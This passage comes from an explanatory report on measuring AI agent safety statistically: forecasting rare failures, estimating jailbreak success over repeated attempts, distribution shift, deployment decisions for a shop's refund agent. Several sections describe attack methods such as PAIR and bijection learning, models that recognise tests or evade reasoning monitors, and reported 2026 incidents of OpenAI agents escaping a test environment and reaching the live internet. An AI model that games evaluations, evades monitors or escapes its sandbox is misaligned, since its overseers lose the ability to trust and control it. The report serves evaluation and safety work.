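Shared weaknesses also make it unreliable to multiply the probabilities of separate stages. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a two-stage example in which a hidden cause is present in a fraction $r$ of cases. The agent passes both stages when the cause is present and neither when it is absent. If $r$ is 1 in 1,000, separate tests will give a probability of 1 in 1,000 for each stage. Multiplying these gives one in a million, but the true probability of passing both is 1 in 1,000. The same mistake is possible if the shop has a second copy of the model approve the first copy's deletions, because a message that deceives one copy will probably deceive the other.

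According to a result by Bishop and Povyakalo, cited by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, testing the stages separately gives no tighter a bound than testing the whole system unless we assume something about the dependence between stages. Without such an assumption, the 2,996 clean runs that bounded a two-stage violation at one in a million would bound it only at about one in a thousand.

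## Projecting from tested queries to deployment

An evaluator may test a few thousand queries before a release, while the deployed model answers billions. A single violation probability averages over all those queries, even though the worst few can account for most of the risk.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the messages the shop receives makes its agent break the record rule 1% of the time, and every other message does so once in a million runs. The overall violation probability is about 1.1 in 100,000, and the dangerous messages contribute 91% of it. A random sample of 300 messages has a 74% chance of containing no dangerous ones. If it contains none, the evaluator would estimate the violation probability at one in a million, about one-eleventh of the true value, even after measuring every sampled message exactly. Running the same 300 messages again can't correct this, so the evaluator needs either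 more messages or a way to infer the risk of the worst untested messages from how risk varies among the tested ones.

### Extrapolating from the ten most dangerous queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to make that inference. They assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. From $m$ test queries, they forecast how dangerous the worst of a much larger number $n$ of deployment queries will be:

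1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p_i$ of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi_i=-\log(-\log p_i)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each score $\psi$, find the share $S(\psi)$ of test queries that score at least as high, and fit the line $\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$ by least squares.
4. Extend the line to the score that only 1 in $n$ queries reaches, $Q_\psi(n)=-(\log n+b)/a$.
5. Convert that score back to a probability, $Q_p(n)=e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$.

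Step 5 turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1, whereas a line fitted to the probabilities themselves could easily pass 1. The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, for which $\log S$ is approximately linear at high scores.

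In terms of probabilities, the line means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $\log Q_p$ by the same factor. Suppose the fitted line gives $10^{-8}$ for the most dangerous 1 in 100 queries and $10^{-6}$ for the most dangerous 1 in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and it keeps shrinking by that factor:

| Share of queries at least this dangerous | Elicitation probability | Source |
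|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10^{-8}$ | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-6}$ | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | $3.2\times10^{-5}$ | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | $4.2\times10^{-4}$ | Forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to the few queries it is based on. If the first value were $10^{-9}$ instead of $10^{-8}$, the last would be about five times higher.

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from the extended line. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the $n$ queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each query once,

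$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

To calculate aggregate risk, the researchers draw ordinary queries from the test results and the rare, dangerous ones from the line extended beyond those results. The aggregate risk can be high even if every query has a low elicitation probability.

The method depends on risk rising gradually from ordinary queries to the worst ones. It would fail on the shop's messages, because 300 messages that each have a one-in-a-million risk show no trend from which to project a risk of 1%. It also needs at least ten queries with estimated probabilities above zero, since a probability of zero has no finite score.

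### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts only against deployments small enough to simulate. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they generated 100,000 queries using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful. They then measured the responses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models (the versions before safety training). In most tests they computed the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, directly from the model's token probabilities.

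Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true value. Other tests used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The baseline was a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, so the harmless majority determines the shape of the tail.

| Measure | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal baseline |
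|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk: mean error in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk: share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency from 1,000 queries: mean error in powers of ten | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk from 1,000 queries: mean error in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Underestimates matter most for safety because they make a model look safer than it is. The line produced about half as many underestimates as the baseline. Its errors were usually overestimates, and this tendency grew with the distance of the extrapolation.

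Across all the worst-query tests, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the mean error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. A developer who makes a single forecast can't tell whether it is one of the large misses.

Two smaller tests came closer to practical questions. In one, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the word would appear in more than half of the answers to the worst query. In the other, they varied the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The line's forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. When no tested prompt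 had pushed the misaligned answer above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 14 points for the line and 18 for the baseline.

All these models are from 2024, and Jones and colleagues never compared a forecast with a real deployment. Their simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but no data yet support that.

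Angell and colleagues have since combined extreme value theory with their importance sampling estimates, and report accurate predictions of both average and worst-case harm on untested queries. A judge reads whole answers, so the evaluator no longer has to choose one harmful sentence in advance, which was one weakness of the earlier method. The new method adds another source of error, because the ten highest estimates will tend to include queries whose risk the sampling overstated.

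### Success after repeated attempts

An attacker doesn't have to stop after one refusal. If $\theta_i$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds on harmful request $i$, and attempts are independent, the attack success rate after $N$ attempts on each of $K$ requests is

$$\text{ASR}(N)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[1-(1-\theta_i)^N\big].$$

The mean success rate of single attempts can't predict this. In all three columns below, an average of 1% of single attempts succeed:

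| Attempts per request | 1% on every request | 9.1% on a tenth of requests, 0.1% on the rest | 50% on one request in 50, 0% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 18.6% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 66.9% | 2.0% |

Real defences show the same effect. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a defence that stopped 99.8% of single attempts failed on 12 of 100 harmful behaviours within 100 attempts, while one that stopped 95.6% failed on 10. If failures had been spread evenly over the behaviours, the two defences would have failed on about 18 and 99 behaviours respectively.

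For large $N$, the success rate depends on the most resistant requests, whereas Jones and colleagues study the most dangerous queries, at the opposite end of the distribution. After 1,000 attempts, the easy requests have all succeeded, so we only need to predict how many of the most resistant ones will still fail.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate the spread with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Their method, SABER, makes $n$ attempts on each request, counts the successes, and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most likely. Under this beta-binomial model, the share of requests that survive $N$ attempts is approximately

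$$1-\text{ASR}(N)\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to non-integers. The most accurate version of SABER in most tests starts from the success rate measured at $n$ attempts and uses only $\alpha$:

$$1-\text{ASR}(N)\approx\big(1-\text{ASR}(n)\big)\left(\frac nN\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If 40% of requests survive 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, about 16% will survive 1,000. A larger $\alpha$ means that the share of surviving requests falls faster as attempts increase, although one passage in the paper states the reverse.

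The main experiment used 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate into the formula for $\text{ASR}(N)$ gave a mean error of 12.04 points. This simpler method treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed, so it tends to underestimate risk. For random changes to the text of requests sent to GPT-4.1-mini, under the HarmBench judge, the simpler method predicted 77.2% and SABER predicted 89.4%, while the true figure was 92.6%.

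The number of attempts can also change which attack looks more effective. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes succeeded less often than a model trained to write attacks on the first attempt, but more often by the fifteenth. By 1,000 attempts, the success rates were 92.6% for random changes and 75.2% for the trained model.

SABER's error rose only from 1.7 to 2.9 points when the researchers fitted it to 40 requests instead of all 159. But Feng and colleagues point out that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe one set of requests under one combination of attack, model and judge. A beta distribution also implies that every request will eventually succeed, which is wrong for an action that software outside the model blocks, such as a refund above the limit in the shop's payment tool.

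### A power that keeps changing

SABER's formula is a power law in which the share of surviving requests falls as a fixed power of $N$, the number of attempts. Biroli (2026) found in *Escaping Alignment* that the power changes. On one model, it drifted from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at 100 to 1,000 attempts. Doubling the number of attempts reduces the surviving share by 7% at a power of 0.1 and by three quarters at a power of 2.

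Biroli explains the drift with a different distribution of success probabilities. Each request has a barrier, the negative logarithm of its mean success probability, and the barriers follow a bell curve across requests. The success probabilities are therefore approximately log-normal. (Jones and colleagues rejected a different baseline, in which the negative logarithm of the probability is log-normal, so the two results don't conflict.) A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely resistant requests than a beta distribution with the same centre, so resistance falls faster as attempts accumulate.

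The test used 400 harmful prompts from the AdvBench benchmark to attack two Qwen models. Biroli fitted both laws to 100 altered versions of each prompt and predicted the surviving share for up to 10,000 versions. The log-normal law was off by a factor of about 1.2 on both models, and the beta law by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. The log-normal law also did better under a stricter judge and on prompts Biroli left out of the fit.

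Other researchers had reported that the surviving share eventually falls exponentially, faster than any power law. Biroli attributes this to the size of the benchmark. After enough attempts, only the hardest prompt still affects the curve. If that prompt's success probability is $p$ and the benchmark has $P$ prompts, the surviving share after $N$ attempts is about $(1-p)^N/P$, which falls exponentially with $N$. A larger benchmark would probably contain a harder prompt.

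These results come from small open models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters in the full study. Most of the attacks also added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a customer of a closed model couldn't do, though a check with altered text gave a similar pattern. The absolute success rates are also doubtful, because people who reviewed a sample of the answers flagged by Biroli's main judge found only 14% of them harmful. The safest use of either law is to extrapolate to a few times the number of attempts tested, then check the prediction with new attempts.

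### Reporting over attack settings

Most attacks have settings, such as the attacker's instructions or the number of rounds, and papers often report only the best result. In May 2026, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, proposed reporting the mean success rate over all tested settings, the best single setting, and the union, which is the share of requests that succeeded under at least one setting. They add a sensitivity measure,

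$$\frac{\text{best}-\text{mean}}{\text{best}},$$

which is 0 when all settings work equally well and approaches 1 when only one of many works. They tried two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests. In PAIR, one model repeatedly revises its prompt to another. Bijection learning hides the request in a code.

| Attack and target | Settings | Mean | Best | Union | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% | 0.43 |
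| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 0.84 |

The mean success rate across settings applies to an attacker who picks a setting at random, the best setting's rate applies to one who knows which setting works best, and the union applies to one who tries them all. The best setting succeeds on 17% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, but a defender who looked only at that figure would miss more than half of the requests that at least one setting can unlock.

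The mean and the union both depend on which settings the researchers include. Adding ineffective settings lowers the mean, while adding any setting can raise the union but never lower it. The extra attempts alone can raise the union. Maple and colleagues conclude that different PAIR templates succeed on different requests. But the three templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests after three rounds. If those successes were independent, the union would have been about 93%, which is higher than the observed 88%. Repeating the best template three times might have reached as many requests. An evaluator who reports a union should also report the result of repeating the best setting for the same number of attempts.

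### Errors that more test runs do not reduce

All these projections assume that deployment resembles the test apart from its size. Statisticians call a difference between the two distribution shift. Jones and colleagues did not study it, and collecting more test runs does nothing to reduce it. The error of a test result has two parts:

$$\hat p-p_{\text{deploy}}=(\hat p-p_{\text{test}})+(p_{\text{test}}-p_{\text{deploy}}).$$

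The first part is sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of runs $n$ grows. The second part does not depend on $n$.

Suppose a share $\delta$ of deployment runs is of a kind that the tests never include, while the rest follow the test distribution. If the tests give an upper bound of $p_U$, the most that one can conclude is

$$p_{\text{deploy}}\le(1-\delta)\,p_U+\delta,$$

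because the agent might fail on every run of the new kind. With $\delta$ at 1%, 300 clean runs give a bound of about 2%, and 30,000 give 1.01%. Three million bring it down only to 1.0001%. To do better, the evaluator has to learn something about the missing 1%.

Attackers can create this kind of shift deliberately. In the simulations by Jones and colleagues, queries arrive at random, and SABER treats attempts as independent. A real attacker reads each refusal, changes the next message, and shares whatever works. Suppose a message makes the shop's agent leak a record half the time, but only one customer in a million would write it. It adds 1 in 2 million to the violation probability. If someone posts it on a forum and it grows to 1% of messages, it adds 1 in 200. Honest users change too, for example by giving an agent longer tasks once they trust it.

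Operators themselves change the system. A new tool adds actions that no earlier run could include, and a new system prompt alters every query at once. A few changes have predictable effects. There is a rule for predicting the effect of changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, but no comparable rule exists for adding a tool. Biroli used results at one temperature to predict success rates at four others, with errors 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of a simpler rule.

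Developers also replace or update models often. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several updates and additions to the GPT-6 family in October 2026. Sometimes a test result is out of date before the model is released. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, tested with its separate biological classifiers switched off, that rarely refused requests for help evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. The results for the first variant were correct, but more runs on it would not have shown how the updated variant behaved.

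An operator can follow gradual changes by repeating the measurements on recent queries. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment and refitting the line as queries arrive. This keeps the sample close to current use, but a sudden change, such as a newly published attack, can cause violations before it appears in the new data.

### Models that recognise tests

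A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two, even if the queries look the same to a person. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the models, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It performed similarly on most alignment evaluations, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings come from the card's highlights, as reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that similar scores from a more aware model suggest a loss of ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time.

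The effect on a violation rate is easy to calculate if one assumes the worst. Suppose the model recognises a share $r$ of test runs, never violates the invariant in those, and otherwise behaves as it does in deployment. Then

$$p_{\text{test}}=(1-r)\,p_{\text{deploy}},\qquad p_{\text{deploy}}\le\frac{p_U}{1-r}.$$

About 30,000 clean runs give a $p_U$ of 1 in 10,000. If the model recognises 90% of tests, the bound for deployment is 1 in 1,000, and at 99.9% it is 1 in 10. More runs lower $p_U$ but leave the factor $1/(1-r)$ unchanged. If the model recognises every test, clean runs provide no evidence about deployment.

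A model that recognises a test doesn't always change its behaviour, so this may be too pessimistic. It may also be too optimistic, because the contrived scenarios that best reveal dangerous behaviour may be exactly the ones the model recognises as tests.

Nobody can measure $r$ directly, so evaluators usually count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research found such statements in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may mention them less often. OpenAI studies a broader habit it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about oversight or feedback from outside the scenario. It warns that this reasoning may not remain readable as training continues. Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test therefore doesn't guarantee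 that it treated the remaining runs as real.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar caution about its own results, in a clarification added six days after publication: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The card also describes OpenAI's attempt to forecast misaligned behaviour by simulating its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Simulated traffic can directly reduce the shift between tests and real work, but only for uses that resemble the traffic it copies.

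## Reporting the results and deciding whether to deploy

An evaluator may have a proof about part of an agent's software, a violation found by search, an estimated probability, and a bound from runs without violations. These results don't combine into one number, and whoever decides on deployment may reasonably ask why a good average isn't enough.

### The case for averages

The argument for averages rests on expected harm. If violations of kind $j$ occur with probability $p_j$ per run and each costs $c_j$, the expected harm per run is

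$$H=\sum_j p_j c_j,$$

which is an average weighted by severity. Suppose the shop's agent sends a 10-dollar voucher to the wrong customer in 1 run out of 200. That costs 5 cents per run, or 2,500 dollars a day at 50,000 runs, and the shop can compare this with what the agent saves in wages. When harms are bounded, add up and can be made good with money, $H$ is what the shop should minimise. A strict invariant against misdirected vouchers would tell it only that the agent is imperfect.

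Expected harm also needs fewer assumptions than most of the bounds in the previous sections. The expected total over $n$ runs is $nH$ even if the runs tend to fail together, because dependence between runs changes how harms cluster but not their mean.

Averages have practical advantages too. They take relatively few runs to estimate, because every run adds information, and two developers can compare results on the same benchmark. They are also stable, since with 1,000 independent runs the standard error of any proportion is at most 1.6 percentage points. Comparisons between models are less reliable than this suggests, though. Angell and colleagues found that which of two models looked safer could change with the number of answers sampled.

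### Where expected harm misleads

Suppose the agent earns the shop 40 cents per run, and one run in 100 million causes a loss of 20 million dollars, more than the shop is worth. The expected harm is 20 cents per run, so the agent looks profitable. But at 50,000 runs a day, the chance that it bankrupts the shop within a year is about 17%. Deciding by expected harm means treating a loss that ends the business like any other cost, as if later gains will make up for it.

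A test would probably miss this loss. The chance of seeing it in 10,000 ordinary runs is 1 in 10,000, so the results of repeated tests would agree closely and all put the loss at zero. Giving the worst violations a very high weight doesn't help if nobody has estimated their probability.

The average also doesn't show who is harmed. Ten thousand customers losing 5 dollars each would add as much to $H$ as one customer losing 50,000 dollars. The shop could repay either loss, but it could not undo the harm if the agent gave a customer's address to a violent former partner.

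The frequency $p_j$ is also not fixed when attackers can repeat and share messages that work, so what matters is how badly the agent behaves on the worst message they can find.

### The cost of tolerating nothing

Rejecting every agent that could ever break an invariant, as these objections might suggest, would rule out almost all agents, because ordinary sampling leaves nearly every tool call possible unless outside software blocks it. The rule also can't guide a choice between an agent that leaks a record once in a billion runs and one that leaks a record in half its runs, because it rejects both.

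The rule also doesn't account for the harm that can come from rejecting a useful agent. If the shop rejects the agent, people will handle the cases instead. Suppose people wrongly delete a record in 10 out of 100,000 cases, while the agent does so in 2. At 50,000 cases a day, rejecting the agent raises the expected number of wrongful deletions from one a day to five. The comparison is fair only if the shop measures both rates in the same way, and few organisations have checked their staff as closely as they check an agent. Thousands of copies of one model can also make the same mistake within an hour, which staff are less likely to do.

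I think the sensible position lies between the two rules.

 Software should enforce an invariant wherever that is cheap, and the remaining violations need probability targets that get stricter as the harm gets worse.

### Targets in aviation and industry

Safety engineers already set targets this way. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The agency's guidance for large aircraft applies that figure to each failure condition separately and allows higher probabilities for less severe ones. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, sets four integrity levels, and the designer picks one based on how much risk the system has to remove.

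| Standard | Category | Highest permitted probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation guidance | Catastrophic, normally with several deaths | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| Aviation guidance | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million per flight hour |
| Aviation guidance | Major | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |
| IEC 61508, highest level | Protection needed at most once a year | 1 in 10,000 each time it is needed |
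| IEC 61508, highest level | Protection in continuous use | 1 in 100 million per hour |

The one-in-a-billion figure came from accident records. Aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. Regulators divided the resulting rate of one per 10 million hours among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft.

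Nobody demonstrates a failure rate this low by testing alone, because by the rule of three it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Engineers calculate the rate from the known failure rates of parts and the independence of backup systems. If two independent systems each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. Engineers usually don't assign a probability to software errors. Instead, the standards require stricter development and checking for more critical software.

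A language model has no parts with recorded failure rates, and a second copy is a poor backup because it has the same weaknesses. The shop can therefore borrow the idea of setting a target for each level of severity more easily than the method of meeting those targets.

It also has to convert the units. If each run takes a minute, 50,000 runs a day are about 833 hours of operation. A limit of 1 in 100,000 per hour would then allow the shop about one violation every 120 days.

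### What the reliability study measured

Rabanser and colleagues took this kind of engineering as their model for testing agents. They defined twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same.
- Robustness: whether accuracy survives tool failures, changes in data formats, and rewordings of the task.
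- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a combined score for both.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted each task five times on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing and files. The τ-bench set had 26 airline customer-service tasks; the other 24 were excluded because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the period, although accuracy rose a good deal.

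Safety improved more clearly. On τ-bench, a language model judge looked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, missing identity checks, and customers persuading the agent to break policy. The newest models had much lower violation rates, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models, which is a concern for a shop that wants an agent to issue refunds.

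The researchers keep safety out of the overall score and treat any decline in safety as violating a hard constraint. But their average safety score uses a capped severity scale, so a violation that ruins the operator counts only four times as much as a trivial one.

The test was also too small to support a strict constraint. With five runs of each of the 26 tasks, or 130 runs in total, even a model with no violations would have an upper bound of about 2.3% on its violation rate. If the five runs of a task always had the same result, the bound would be 10.9%.

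Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum scores an agent must meet before it moves from a pilot to production, with higher minimums for agents that act without human review. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when no one reviews its actions.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two similar-looking measures describe repeated runs, and confusing them can reverse a conclusion. For one task, pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability $s$, then

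$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-s)^k,\qquad \text{pass}^k=s^k.$$

For an agent that succeeds on 90% of runs, the two measures quickly diverge:

| Runs | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 72.9% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 34.9% |

Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can check ten drafts and keep the best one. The shop gives each customer one run and needs all of those runs to go well, so pass^k is a closer match.

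In a small example from Gupta's (2025) *ReliabilityBench*, an agent making simulated travel bookings succeeded on 87.5% of single runs, and it succeeded in both of two runs on 75.0% of tasks. If the first figure averages both runs, no task failed twice, so pass@2, the share of tasks with at least one success in two runs, was 100%. The same results can therefore support a claim of 75% or 100%.

To estimate either measure from $n$ runs with $c$ successes, an evaluator can count groups of $k$ runs. The share of groups in which every run succeeded is

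$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k}=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs, 84 of the 120 possible groups of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 70%. Cubing the observed 90% success rate gives 72.9%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average. With several tasks, the evaluator should calculate pass^k for each task and then take the mean. An agent that always succeeds on one task and succeeds 80% of the time on another has an average success rate of 90%, but its average pass^10 is 55%, well above the 34.9% in the table.

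In safety evaluations, the meanings of pass^k and pass@k depend on what counts as success. If success is a run without a violation, pass^k is the probability that all $k$ runs are clean, and pass@k is the probability that at least one is, which is of no interest to the operator. For an attacker, success is a violation, so pass@k is the probability of at least one violation in $k$ runs, which equals one minus the operator's pass^k.

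### Deciding about the refund agent

Suppose the shop has so far written its refund limit only into the agent's instructions, and the payment tool pays whatever the agent requests. The shop expects 50,000 runs a day. Its evaluators have three results:

- In 2,000 ordinary runs, the agent never broke the limit.
- A search found a message, falsely claiming that a supervisor had already approved the refund, that made the agent pay 900 dollars. When the evaluators repeated the message 20 times, the agent broke the limit in 8 runs.
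- Splitting gave an estimated violation probability of 2 in 100,000 for ordinary customers.

The estimate implies about one violation a day. It is consistent with the clean record, because an agent with that violation probability has a 96% chance of completing 2,000 runs without a violation. The clean record alone gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the violation probability, which would allow up to 75 violations a day.

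By Markov's inequality, dividing the estimate by 20 gives a lower limit of one in a million with 95% confidence, or one violation every 20 days. The evidence is therefore consistent with anything from one violation every 20 days to 75 a day, and the best single estimate is about one a day.

None of these rates covers the message that the search found. If someone published it and 100 people a day tried it, the shop could expect about 40 violations a day from them alone, and nothing would cap the size of each refund.

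Suppose that 5,000 runs a day include a refund and that 100 of these refunds legitimately exceed 500 dollars. A supervisor needs a minute to review each request. The shop can deploy the agent unchanged, build the limit into the payment tool, or have the tool require a supervisor's approval for every refund.

| | Deploy unchanged | Limit in the payment tool | Approval for every refund |
|---|---|---|---|
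| Expected violations a day | About 1, more under attack | 0, by proof | 0, by proof |
| Most the agent can refund to one customer in a run without approval | No limit | 500 dollars | Nothing |
| Undeserved refunds of up to 500 dollars | Possible | Possible | Only if the supervisor misses them |
| Approval requests a day | 100 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Supervisors' time a day | 1.7 hours | 1.7 hours | 83 hours |

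Building the limit into the tool is clearly better than deploying the agent unchanged. It removes the violations and takes no more of the supervisors' time, because refunds above 500 dollars already needed approval. The one-off cost of changing the tool is small compared with an unlimited loss.

The shop can use expected harm to choose between the other two options, because the remaining losses are bounded and it can absorb them. If 1% of refunds are undeserved and these average 40 dollars, the shop loses 2,000 dollars a day. Reviewing the other 4,900 refunds would take about 82 hours and cost 2,450 dollars at 30 dollars an hour, which is more than the review could save even if supervisors caught every mistake. Supervisors would also probably become careless after the first few hundred. If undeserved refunds rose to 2%, the review could pay for itself as long as supervisors caught at least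 61% of them.

An attacker could still collect 500 dollars in each of many runs. The shop should count refunds from the customer's whole history and set a second limit on the tool's total daily payout. The proof of the second limit has the same form as the proof of the first, but uses one running total for all customers. The second limit also contains the damage if a new kind of fraud deceives many copies of the agent at once.

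The decision would be harder if the same figures described leaked records and the shop couldn't restrict the e-mail tool. One leak a day would expose 365 customers a year to harm that may be irreversible. If someone reviewed every e-mail before it was sent and caught 90% of leaks, one would still get through every ten days. The shop might then have to use the agent only for work that doesn't involve e-mail, unless staff leak records more often than the agent does.

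### A one-page report

The shop could publish its results in one table, with the assumptions beside each number. The table may include an average score, but each invariant needs its own results.

| Item | Result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Refunds to one customer in one run stay within 500 dollars unless a supervisor has approved more | Refunds in earlier runs don't count |
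| System tested | Named versions of the model, instructions, tools and sampling settings | Any change requires new tests |
| Check | Exact comparison with the payment ledger | The ledger records every payment |
| Ordinary runs | 0 violations in 2,000; at most 0.15% with 95% confidence | Independent runs, with messages like those in deployment |
| Search | 1 violating message in 3,000 tried; 8 violations in 20 repeats | Proves a violation is possible, gives no overall rate |
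| Rare-event estimate | 2 in 100,000; at least 1 in a million with 95% confidence | Ordinary customers; the runs may have missed some kinds of violation |
| Exposure | About 1 violation a day before the tool was changed | 50,000 runs a day and no attack |
| Proof for the new tool | No violation is reachable | All refunds go through the tool, only supervisors record approvals, and checking and reserving money is one step |
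| Usefulness | 90% of tasks completed correctly and without a violation | Measured before the change, so due for a repeat |
| Not covered | Undeserved refunds within the limit, leaks, deletions, bad advice | Separate tests |
| Decision | Deploy with the limit in the tool | Stop all refunds if one exceeds the limit without approval |

The rule in the last row is much stricter than the estimate of one violation a day might suggest. Before the change, one excessive refund a day would have been expected, but after it, a single one would mean that one of the proof's assumptions was false, and nobody could say how many more would follow. An operator's response to a single violation should therefore depend on what it had claimed beforehand.

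### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

OpenAI faced a violation of this second kind on September 20, 2026. A research model in training was doing a search task with a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to have access to the live internet. It gained limited access and sent queries to a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools.

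The direct harm from querying a chatbot was probably slight, and one breach would barely change an average over many training episodes. In its explanation, quoted by IANS, OpenAI said, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This one also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. OpenAI made the restart depend on confirming that the gap was closed and on further adversarial testing of the system, and set no acceptable rate of breaches.

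Earlier events make it hard to isolate the September breach as the cause of the pause. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and that hundreds took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and announced stronger controls in August. The September breach was the first it had disclosed since then, so it was also evidence that the new controls were inadequate. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, adds that the second pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents involving federal websites, while lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down.

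OpenAI resumed frontier training on October 1 with internet access barred, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. During the pause, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It conceded that safety arguments for AI would be difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.
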